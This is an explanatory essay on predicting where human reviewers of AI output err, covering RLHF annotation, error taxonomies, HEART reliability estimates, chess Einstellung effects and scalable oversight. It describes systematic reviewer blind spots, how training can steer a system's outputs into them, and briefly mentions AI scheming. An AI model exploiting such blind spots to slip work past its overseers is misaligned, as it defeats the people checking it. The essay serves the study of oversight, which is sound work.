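# Modeling human error to predict where oversight of AI will fail

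## What it means for a human reviewer to be wrong

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems produce. Some reviewers rate or compare outputs to train a system, and others check finished work before anyone uses it. Both groups make mistakes, often in patterns. An error model is any rule or fitted model that predicts how likely a reviewer is to make a mistake on a given item, or what form the mistake will take. If such models worked well, developers could identify in advance which judgments to distrust and send those for a second review.

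In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that developers depend on human judgment at every stage of making an AI behave as people want, from choosing the training data to auditing the system and watching it work. They list weaknesses in this supervision, including biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and a lack of the expertise needed to verify an answer.

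### How a judgment gets into an AI system

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and annotators (people who label data) rank them. In the simplest case an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one.
2. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
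3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on these rankings. It can then score any output, including outputs that no person has ever read.
4. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Human mistakes spread at the third step. A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons will mostly average out a single slip by one annotator. But if annotators keep preferring the wrong answer on some kind of question, the training data look the same as if people really wanted that answer, and the reward model will score new outputs as if they did.

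*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, and that in production they usually keep updating the preference data and the reward model rather than running the pipeline once. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF in a wider family of methods, some of which skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Those methods still start from a person choosing between outputs, so the person's errors still matter.

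Reviewers can also make mistakes when approving finished work, such as when an AI agent writes a program or drafts a plan and a person decides whether to accept it. This kind of review is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. A mistake here affects that piece of work immediately, rather than through training.

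### Right answers, and two ways to miss them

To call a judgment wrong, we need a right answer to compare it with. A gold label usually stands in for that answer. It is the best available correct answer and often comes from an expert. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the truth were available for every item, there would be no need for annotators, so gold labels normally cover only a sample. For the remaining items, teams tend to treat the majority's answer as correct, which means that a mistake most annotators share is counted as a right answer.

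Treating a human label as the truth distorts other measurements too. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI judge are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of items (81% where both are right, 1% where both are wrong), so scoring the AI judge against the human will put its accuracy at 82%. If the two share their mistakes, the same method can overstate the judge's accuracy instead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for unrelated mistakes, but it requires knowing the human's error rates.

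A reviewer who must accept or reject an output can make two kinds of error, a false approval of a bad output or a false rejection of a good one. One error rate can rise while the other falls, and overall accuracy can hide the change. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), committees of three people judged plans that an AI agent might carry out. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided committees gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. Committees with AI help were right on 81.2% or 84.9% of these plans, depending on the kind of help, though they did better than unaided committees on the safe ones. The aided committees therefore made more false approvals, which are the more serious error when the concern is dangerous actions. The comparison was observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the gap.

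### Disagreement without error

Reviewers can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public datasets of human preferences. It attributes fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error, and the rest to ambiguous tasks and to people wanting different things. Counting disagreements is therefore a poor way to count mistakes, because it includes differences of taste and misses every mistake that the annotators made together.

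Coyne's main point is that what counts as an error also depends on the annotators' role. Suppose an annotator marks an answer as harmless and the company disagrees. If the company hired annotators to extend its own judgment to more cases, the annotator is wrong by definition. If it hired them as witnesses to some fact, either side could be mistaken. If the annotators represent the public and have the authority to settle the matter, the company cannot overrule them just by calling their vote an error.

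We can look for mistakes without taking sides on values by holding people to their own standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which four annotators labelled whether the second sentence followed from the first in 500 pairs, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. An annotator who then rejects their own label and explanation has made a mistake by their own standards.

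### Random error, systematic error and pooling

A random error varies from one judgment to the next. The reviewer was tired, or misread a word, and might well get the same item right tomorrow. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of item. Chew and colleagues write the error that annotator *i* makes on item *j* at time *t* as a sum of three parts:

error = β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

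Here β<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of the item, regardless of who judges it. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term ρ<sub>i</sub> is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as a lack of medical knowledge that leads someone to reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. The last term, σ<sub>ijt</sub>, is momentary noise. The sum raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer.

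In the sentence-pair data, the log-odds of an error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), then between annotators (0.30), then between occasions (0.22). The errors were far from purely random. But the reference answer was the annotators' own consensus, so these figures exclude any mistake they all shared.

The practical difference between random and systematic error shows up when developers pool several reviewers. Take five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

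- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On items that mislead people, so that each reviewer is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. Apart from chance variation, the five reviewers will look just as united in a wrong answer on these items as in a right answer on the others.

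Real work mixes both kinds of item. Suppose a tenth of the items are misleading and the rest are ordinary:

| Reviewers per item | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Right overall | Share of remaining mistakes that fall on misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% | 21% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 77% | 36% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 89% | 86% |

Overall accuracy climbs, which is what a project manager would see. But it can never pass 90%, and by the last row nearly all the surviving mistakes are systematic. (The sums assume that reviewers err independently on each item; where their errors are correlated, extra reviewers add less.)

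Something like the misleading tenth appears in real data. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided three-person committees were right on 62.5% of all 3,957 items, which the researchers chose partly for their difficulty. The committees were right on only 36.7% of the items that one leading AI model got wrong, which are the items where a human check can add the most.

### Where the question comes from

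The case for studying reviewers in their own right goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Much safety research at the time focused on machine learning and treated the human as a fixed source of answers, but Irving and Askell thought the human side was just as uncertain. People answer badly because they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge, or can't do all the thinking the question requires. Irving and Askell define the right answer as roughly what the person would say if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and as long as they liked to think. They expected some disagreements over values to remain even under those conditions.

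"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed using only people in experiments on debate, a scheme in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. AI systems at the time could not argue well enough, so people would play the debaters. In one informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge who was present throughout sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two informal trials prove little, but they illustrate the kind of error the paper was concerned with, which has a cause that people could find and fix.

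They also asked whether one can tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill at judging carries over between subjects, and which kinds of question people answer well. Even partial answers would be useful, because developers who know that people judge some topic badly can stop asking them about it and train the AI to admit uncertainty there.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since built on this work in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which has a section on "systematic human error". The section assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it right away, and that the AI knows more about the task than the people rating its work. The raters may have help from other AIs, but those are also less expert than the AI under review. The agenda's example is a rater who has to judge code and cannot tell from reading it whether it will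 run. Its questions include whether to give confident raters more weight, whether raters should talk before they vote, and how long they should spend on each choice. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge work that they could not judge reliably unaided.

Human error is tractable to model if we assume that the right answer can be known, but this assumption will not always hold. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming, or hiding aims of its own. Experts may disagree, in which case there is no agreed right answer to measure a reviewer against.

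*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that psychologists have documented distortions of judgment for decades, such as people's tendency to skew their estimates toward the first number they see, but that researchers have rarely applied those findings to people rating open-ended text.

### Four things an error model might predict

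"Predicting human error" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty. In rising order, an error model might predict:

1. how many judgments are wrong;
2. which items the wrong judgments fall on;
3. which wrong answer the reviewer gives;
4. whether the prediction still holds after an AI has trained on the feedback.

The error rate is the easiest to measure, since it requires only a sample of items with gold labels. It is enough to correct a total or decide how many reviewers to hire, but it doesn't show which judgments are more likely to be wrong. Some safety proposals need only an error rate. A 2025 post from AISI, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that we don't know which ones, and looks for a form of debate that stays safe despite those errors. A reader asked how to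 check ε on questions that have no gold label. The reply was that on some questions a larger and more expert team with more time will give better answers to compare against, which helps only where such a team exists.

Locating the errors is harder. In the sentence-pair data of Chew and colleagues, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but the researchers identified those items from the annotations themselves, so ambiguity could not have served as a warning. Features visible in the text beforehand, such as sentence length or shared words, barely predicted errors. Agreement among reviewers is also a weak guide. Shi and colleagues tested how well it separated a committee's right answers from its wrong ones, and it scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

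Predicting which wrong answer a reviewer will give matters less when the reviewer is choosing between two outputs, because there is only one way to be wrong. It matters a great deal when reviewers give scores, write corrections or explain what a program does. For example, a reviewer who gives a four to an answer worth five does less harm than one who gives it a one. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes this point about labels on a scale. If the wrong scores are biased in a known direction, developers can correct for the bias, but they can't if they know only that the scores are unreliable.

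The fourth prediction is the hardest because training changes what reviewers see. Developers measure an error rate on one set of questions and outputs, then use the feedback to train a system that produces different outputs. The AISI post distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those they receive once debaters have learned to play well, and warns that the two sets may have little in common. If reviewers are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but training steers the system's outputs into that 1%, they will be wrong nearly every time.

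## Kinds of human error and what each lets one predict

Psychologists and safety engineers classified human errors decades before anyone rated a language model's output, mostly to explain accidents or to learn how the mind controls action. A classification can also serve as a model for predicting errors, provided that each kind of error has a trigger someone could spot before the error happens.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) calls it a myth that errors come out of the blue. One of his examples is trains passing signals set to stop. British studies found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests that badly placed or hard-to-see signals are more to blame than careless drivers. Part of the pattern may only reflect that more trains pass some signals than others. Still, a railway that knew which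 signals they were could predict where many of next year's cases would happen without knowing anything about the drivers.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

James Reason sorts errors by where things went wrong between the intention and the result. In a slip, the plan was fine but the person did something else, as when a reviewer means to click "reject" and clicks "approve". In a lapse, the person forgot to do part of the plan. In a mistake, in the narrow sense, the person did exactly what they planned but the plan was wrong, as when a reviewer reads code carefully and wrongly concludes that it works.

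The classic study of slips is by the psychologist Donald Norman. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In his account, the mind stores routines for familiar sequences of action. An intention activates a large routine, which activates smaller ones inside it, and each of these fires when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. The match need not be exact, and that leaves room for several kinds of slip:

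- In a capture error, a stronger habit takes over. Norman means to drive to the fish store, but the route is nearly the same as his route home. If the routine for the turn-off isn't active at the right moment, he arrives home without any fish.
- In a mode error, the person misjudges what state a device is in, and types text into an editor that is waiting for commands.
- In a description error, the person specifies the action too loosely and carries it out on a similar object. They put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup.
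- When a routine loses its activation, the person finds themselves staring into the refrigerator with no idea why they came.

Reason names three conditions that promote such errors: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention that is elsewhere, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. He estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips come from strong habits. Suppose a company's annotators have spent months using a scale where 7 is the best score, and the company switches to one where 1 is the best. Without looking at the items, we can expect slips just after the switch, and we can expect them to follow the old scale, with high numbers going to good items.

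The form of a slip is often predictable, as well as its timing. Reason argues that when the mind lacks something it needs for the right response, such as attention or knowledge, it falls back on a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting. A children's game exploits this by having one child ask another a run of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then ask what you call the white of an egg. Nearly everyone answers "yolk". But theory can't always explain the form a slip takes. Norman records a person who said "pencil" when they meant "coin", and admits that his model allows for such a substitution but doesn't explain why that word came out.

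Reason also lists the conditions under which trained inspectors miss defects, and these apply to code review almost unchanged. An interruption may stop the inspector before they reach the defect. They may finish the job while tired, preoccupied or in a hurry. They may not expect a problem in that location, or they may find one defect and miss another close to it. A review tool could record several of these conditions by logging, for example, which file was open when the reviewer stopped and which lines are next to a bug they have already flagged.

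### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided behavior into three levels according to how people control what they are doing. Skill-based behavior runs smoothly without conscious attention, and people can't say what information they are using. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can usually report. Knowledge-based behavior begins when no rule fits, and the person has to set an explicit goal and reason from a mental model of how the system works.

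People can use the same information differently at each level. A person working by rules treats an indicator as a sign of what to do, while a person reasoning from knowledge treats it as a symbol from which to draw inferences. Rasmussen illustrates the difference with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An operator told Congress that he had read a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew's search for the right procedure when nobody had written one for what was happening.

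A green tick from an automated test suite can mislead a code reviewer in much the same way. A reviewer who treats the tick as a sign follows the rule "the tests pass, so approve", while one who treats it as a symbol considers what the tests check. If the person who wrote a faulty change also wrote weak tests for it, the reviewer sees the same tick, and following the rule means approving the faulty change.

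Reason combined this scheme with his own in the generic error-modelling system, or GEMS. *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a King Saud University lecture, outlines GEMS. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level and happen before the person notices a problem. Mistakes happen afterwards, while the person is trying to solve it. People try stored rules first and turn to slower reasoning only when the rules fail.

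Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. A rule-based mistake often comes from applying a good rule in the wrong situation. Reason's example is a doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the signs of meningitis. Rule-based mistakes can also come from a bad rule that has not yet caused trouble. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician habitually bent old wires back when he should have removed them. Knowledge-based mistakes occur in new situations, where people have too little information, hold too few facts in mind at once and favor evidence for what they already believe.

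The kinds might look like this in practice:

| Kind | Reviewing a code change | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Approves the wrong one of two open changes | Prefers the right-hand answer and clicks the left |
| Lapse | Takes a call and never returns to the last file | Forgets to look up a citation they meant to check |
| Rule-based mistake | Approves because the tests pass, although they don't cover the changed lines | Picks the answer with more citations, although the citations don't support it |
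| Knowledge-based mistake | Misjudges how two unfamiliar programs will interact | Accepts a flawed proof in a field they don't know |

In GEMS, errors at the skill-based and rule-based levels are "strong but wrong", meaning that the person gives a response that usually works. An observer who knows the usual response can therefore foresee the error. Knowledge-based mistakes vary much more, which makes them harder to predict. People make fewer of them in total because they spend less time at that level, but a larger share of their attempts at that level fail. If this is right, a developer can expect reviewers to have the highest error rates on items that are new to them, and those errors to be the hardest to predict.

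### Which errors people notice

Slips should be easier to notice than mistakes, because you can catch a slip by comparing what you did with what you intended. After a mistake, the action matches the plan, so nothing looks wrong. In a passage in a Flight Safety Foundation publication, Reason adds that even after people find a mistake, they may go on debating whether it was one.

Measurements only partly support the idea that mistakes are harder to notice than slips, and the difference seems to depend a good deal on the task. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews two laboratory studies. In one, by Allwood, 16 people solved statistics problems while thinking aloud, and noticed 87% of their errors of execution but only 52% of their errors of method. In the other, by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people made 1,277 errors while using a database.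 Under one set of conditions, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses, 6% of their rule-based mistakes and 32% of their knowledge-based mistakes. Under the other set, the three rates were similar, at 16%, 14% and 18%.

Noticing an error probably depends on feedback in particular. *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes. Alexander reports that the largest share of them, 39.5%, came to light through their outcome. The diary couldn't include errors that nobody noticed, so the actual number of errors was higher. Annotators get very little of this feedback. Someone who picks the worse of two answers moves on to the next pair without seeing anything go wrong.

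In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Barker estimated that staff made about 51,000 such errors in a year, compared with 36 reports on file. If reviewers are similarly unaware of their errors, the number of votes they later withdraw is nearly useless as a measure of how often they are wrong.

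### From kinds to probabilities

Nuclear plants and chemical works need estimates of how often people will fail at a task, as well as a classification of their errors. Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that produces these estimates. Rasmussen was wary of it because he thought the need for predictions had already pushed engineers into several premature attempts at measurement.

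One of the simplest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J.C. Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst matches the task to one of nine general types, each with its own base rate of error, and then adjusts the rate for conditions that make errors more likely:

P(error) = B × [(E<sub>1</sub> − 1)p<sub>1</sub> + 1] × [(E<sub>2</sub> − 1)p<sub>2</sub> + 1] × …

B is the base rate, and E<sub>i</sub> is the most that condition *i* can multiply it by. The analyst chooses p<sub>i</sub>, from 0 to 1, to represent how fully the condition is present. The bracket equals 1 when p<sub>i</sub> is 0 and E<sub>i</sub> when p<sub>i</sub> is 1. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom.

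Suppose a programmer reviews a change in something of a hurry, in slightly unfamiliar code. HEART's base rate for complex work that demands a high level of comprehension and skill is 0.16. An analyst puts time pressure at a tenth of its worst level and unfamiliarity at a twentieth:

- time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0
- unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.05 + 1 = 1.8
- chance of error: 0.16 × 2.0 × 1.8 = 0.58

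Without the time pressure the estimate falls to 0.29, so the method gives a manager some idea of how much a less hurried schedule would help. But analysts can get very different estimates for the same programmer. If a second analyst doubles both settings, the result is 0.16 × 3.0 × 2.6 = 1.25, which has to be capped at 1 because a probability can't be higher. If a third analyst keeps the original settings but classes code review as a routine, highly practiced task, the base rate is 0.02 and the estimate falls to 0.07.

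The multipliers also rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable data on the multipliers. They judged 32 of the original 38 conditions fit to keep, some because new studies agreed with the old value and others because they found no evidence against it. They raised the multiplier from 1.2 to 3 for inconsistent displays and procedures, which would include a rating guide that contradicts itself.

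*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) cites a 1997 validation in which Kirwan and colleagues tested the accuracy of HEART and two other methods. All three were reasonably accurate, and none outperformed the others.

Disagreement between analysts has been a bigger problem. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews a European exercise in which 15 teams assessed two scenarios at a German nuclear plant. At first nobody could compare the results, because the teams had broken the work into different steps. Even after the organizers told everyone which failures to estimate, the answers in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude. Teams that used the same method also disagreed, partly because they took their numbers from different tables in its handbook. Only one or two teams used HEART.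 The exercise also had no data on real operators to show which teams were right.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) did have such data. It compared the predictions of nine teams with the performance of real crews in a simulator. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed either of the two easier tasks. Most methods ranked the tasks roughly correctly, apart from some confusion over which of the two hardest was worse. Teams that used the same method usually came within about a factor of ten of each other, but many of them underestimated the chance of failure on the task that every crew failed. SPAR-H, which Bell and Holroyd describe as a descendant of HEART, gave less consistent numbers than the other methods. The study did not test HEART itself.

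With only four crews, nobody can say what the true error rates were. The ranking looks more trustworthy than the probabilities, and a ranking is often all a developer needs to decide which work gets a second review. But HEART ranks conditions, not individual changes, because it assigns the same probability to every change that the programmer reviews under the same conditions. Bell and Williams now include a multiplier of 2.4 for the difference between four in the afternoon and three in the morning, so a developer can use HEART to single out the night shift but not to find which of the night's forty approvals were wrong.

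### A model that predicts the wrong answer

Arithmetic offers the strongest example of an error model that makes predictions about single items. Suppose a pupil works out 305 − 167 and writes 262 instead of 138. The pupil has taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 7 − 5 = 2, 6 − 0 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2. We can now predict both which problems the pupil will get wrong and what the pupil will write. The pupil will get 58 − 32 right, because it involves no borrowing, but will answer 52 − 38 with 26 instead of 14.

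John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a computer program they built on this idea in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They represented subtraction as a network of small procedures and created bugs by replacing a correct procedure with a faulty one. The program ran these bugs on the problems in a pupil's test and searched for a bug, or a combination of bugs, that reproduced the pupil's answers, both right and wrong. Different bugs produce different patterns of answers. For example, a pupil solving 305 − 167 who borrows from the zero by turning it into a 9, but forgets to take one from the 3, will answer 238 instead of 138.

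Brown and Burton tried the program on about 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. It found a consistent bug in fewer than half of the pupils. The rest included some who got nearly everything right, some who made careless slips and some whose errors matched no procedure in the program.

Brown and Kurt VanLehn then tried to explain where bugs come from, in *Repair Theory* (1980). They proposed that a pupil who has learned the method with a step missing gets stuck on problems that need that step, and then improvises, perhaps by skipping the operation or by doing a similar one that is possible. They could generate many of the known bugs by deleting steps and applying a small set of such repairs. Unlike a catalog of past errors, the theory can also predict bugs that no teacher has yet reported.

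The main limit on prediction is that a pupil's bugs can change. A pupil who gets stuck at the same place twice may improvise differently the second time, as Brown and VanLehn expected. When VanLehn later retested pupils after a short interval, many no longer showed the same bug. If repair theory is right, we should be better at predicting where a pupil will get stuck than what they will do next.

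Subtraction is also an especially easy case for diagnosing errors. Each problem has one right answer, few steps and a standard method, and the digits of a wrong answer give evidence of how the pupil reached it. When a reviewer wrongly approves a change, the only evidence is the approval itself, which dozens of faulty rules could produce. To diagnose reviewers in the same way, developers would probably need to ask them for reasons or corrections along with the verdict.

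### Sorting errors afterwards and finding them beforehand

Researchers apply most error taxonomies to errors that have already happened, which is easier than predicting them. Even then, the categories overlap. Norman points out that many of his slips would fit more than one category and that most have several causes. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, which uses Reason's categories, also found errors that belonged in more than one. Two careful coders can therefore disagree about the same error. Classifying errors from the record of a review is harder still, because the categories depend on what the reviewer intended, and a false approval looks the same in the log whether it was a slip or a mistake.

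*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* examined three methods for identifying risks in advance and found weak to moderate reliability and validity. The methods identify hazards in whole systems, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well one person's errors can be predicted.

There is better evidence that one can predict the kind of error from the task. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* found mostly slips and lapses when junior doctors carried out physical procedures, such as leaving the tourniquet on after inserting a line. When they had to set priorities, they mostly made rule-based mistakes, such as ordering a heart tracing before checking that the patient could breathe.

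Rule-based mistakes look like the most promising kind to predict item by item. People can usually report the rules they use, and once we know a rule we can search for the items where it fails. For example, if code reviewers approve any change that passes its tests, the dangerous changes are those that pass tests which never run the changed lines, and a program can list these before review. For slips and lapses, it is easier to predict when they will happen (around interruptions, layout changes and the ends of long shifts) than where, though some are also likely in particular places, such as the lines beside a bug the reviewer has just found. For knowledge-based mistakes, we can flag an item as risky because the reviewer has seen nothing like it, but we will seldom know which wrong conclusion they will reach. The flag has to depend on the reviewer as well as the item, since a newcomer may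 have to reason from scratch about a change that a senior engineer handles by rule.

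## How expertise changes errors

A newcomer and a senior engineer reviewing the same code change tend to make different kinds of mistakes, as well as different numbers of them. Psychologists have studied this difference most closely in chess, where researchers can measure skill quite precisely from serious players' numerical ratings.

### What experts learn to see

In *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), a master, an intermediate player and a novice each saw a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the intermediate player about 8 and the novice about 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random, so a better general memory can't explain it.

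The players' glances and long pauses showed which pieces they had taken in together. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. A chunk usually contains pieces that belong together in play, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

In later theories, a chunk also reminds the player of a move or plan that has worked before and draws attention to the part of the board that matters. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that world-class players reach good moves sooner than weaker experts do, without considering many more moves.

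As people learn a task, they move from what James Reason calls the knowledge-based level to the rule-based level, where they err less often and more predictably. An experienced code reviewer's remaining mistakes should therefore cluster in code that looks familiar but differs in an important way.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The best evidence for this kind of error concerns the Einstellung effect (roughly, "mental set"), in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several such puzzles, people had to get 20 from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, but over 80% missed a much quicker one, 23 − 3. Then they had to get 25 from jugs of 28, 76 and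 3, where the old method fails and 28 − 3 works. 64% found no solution, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles.

Luchins's subjects had only a few minutes' experience. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested whether the effect also holds for people with years of it. They showed 34 strong chess players a position with two winning lines and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. One line was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only that win still worked. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second position.

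| Group | Standard deviations above the average player | Players | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
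| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Seeing the familiar win lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Masters who could see it did about as well as Class B players who couldn't, and in an ordinary game a Class B player has almost no chance against a master. The groups are small (18% is two masters out of eleven), but a second experiment with 36 other experts gave a similar result. These players looked for the best move in four positions where a familiar move was tempting but another was better. The top group found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. In one position the familiar move loses by force, and only 13% of the candidate masters found the best move.

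After finding the first answer, all the players who failed kept looking for a shorter win, and they spent about as long on it as the players who succeeded. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports an eye-tracking study of other candidate masters. While these players said they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate.

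Experts also failed to predict this effect in each other. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve other strong players and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the short one. They guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. A developer who asks senior reviewers which items will fool their colleagues may therefore get far too optimistic answers.

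In these experiments the strongest players were the least affected, and players below candidate master who tried the original position all failed too, so the results don't mean that experts are more rigid than novices. Stronger players do err more often on some chess positions, but not on the ones used here. Other evidence that experience can hurt is mixed. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about baseball did worse on word puzzles when their knowledge of baseball suggested the wrong answer. They also cite a finding that bartenders and waitresses misjudge the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication reversed that result.

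The chess results suggest one reason why a reviewer who spots a familiar bug may miss a more serious one beside it, even while sincerely looking for more. Telling the reviewer to look again may not help much. It might be better to fix the first bug and show them the code again, or to bring in a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's comments. The second option has some support from chess. Players who started with the position without the smothered mate solved it in 37 seconds on average, while comparable players who had already struggled with the original position took 78 seconds.

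### When expert judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition often goes right. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can see are reliably connected to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had a chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking individual stocks fails the first, no matter how long someone has done it.

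Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

James Shanteau had approached the question in 1992 by asking which professions produce good experts. He put livestock judges and chess masters among the good ones, and clinical psychologists and stockbrokers among the poor ones. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists, depending on the task. He concluded that the features of the task matter a great deal, and listed ten that favor good judgment. Here is roughly how they apply to two kinds of AI output:

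| Experts do better when | Checking a short program | Judging a research proposal |
|---|---|---|
| the thing they judge holds still | yes | mostly |
| they judge things rather than behavior | yes | often not, if it concerns how an AI will behave |
| experts agree about what they see | usually | often not |
| the problem is fairly predictable | yes | no |
| people expect some errors | yes | yes |
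| the task repeats | often | seldom |
| feedback is available | yes, by running it | months later, if anyone does the project |
| objective analysis is possible | yes, with tests | rarely |
| they can split the problem into parts | yes | partly |
| decision aids are common | yes | no |

People who review AI outputs, not only annotators, often get poor feedback. An engineer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it for weeks, or at all if a colleague fixes it without telling them. False rejections are even harder to learn from, because nobody uses the rejected work and discovers that it was fine. Annotators who learn only how often they agree with one another will get better at predicting their colleagues' judgments, but not necessarily at judging correctly.

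The environment may also be irregular, because developers keep replacing the system under review. A reviewer might have learned, for example, that clumsy prose goes with factual errors. That cue may have worked for last year's model but be useless for this year's, which writes smoothly even when its facts are wrong. Developers can supply some of the missing feedback by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and immediately telling reviewers which ones they missed. But the seeded errors have to resemble the ones the current system makes, or reviewers will learn the wrong cues.

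### Wrong cues and inconsistent judgment

A reviewer who is often wrong may be looking at the wrong things, or may be looking at the right things and weighing them differently each time. In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a way to tell these apart, now called the lens model. In this model, a judge can't see the truth directly and has to infer it from visible cues. For a reviewer who scores the accuracy of AI answers, the cues might be length, confident tone, the number of citations, and whether the citations support the claims.

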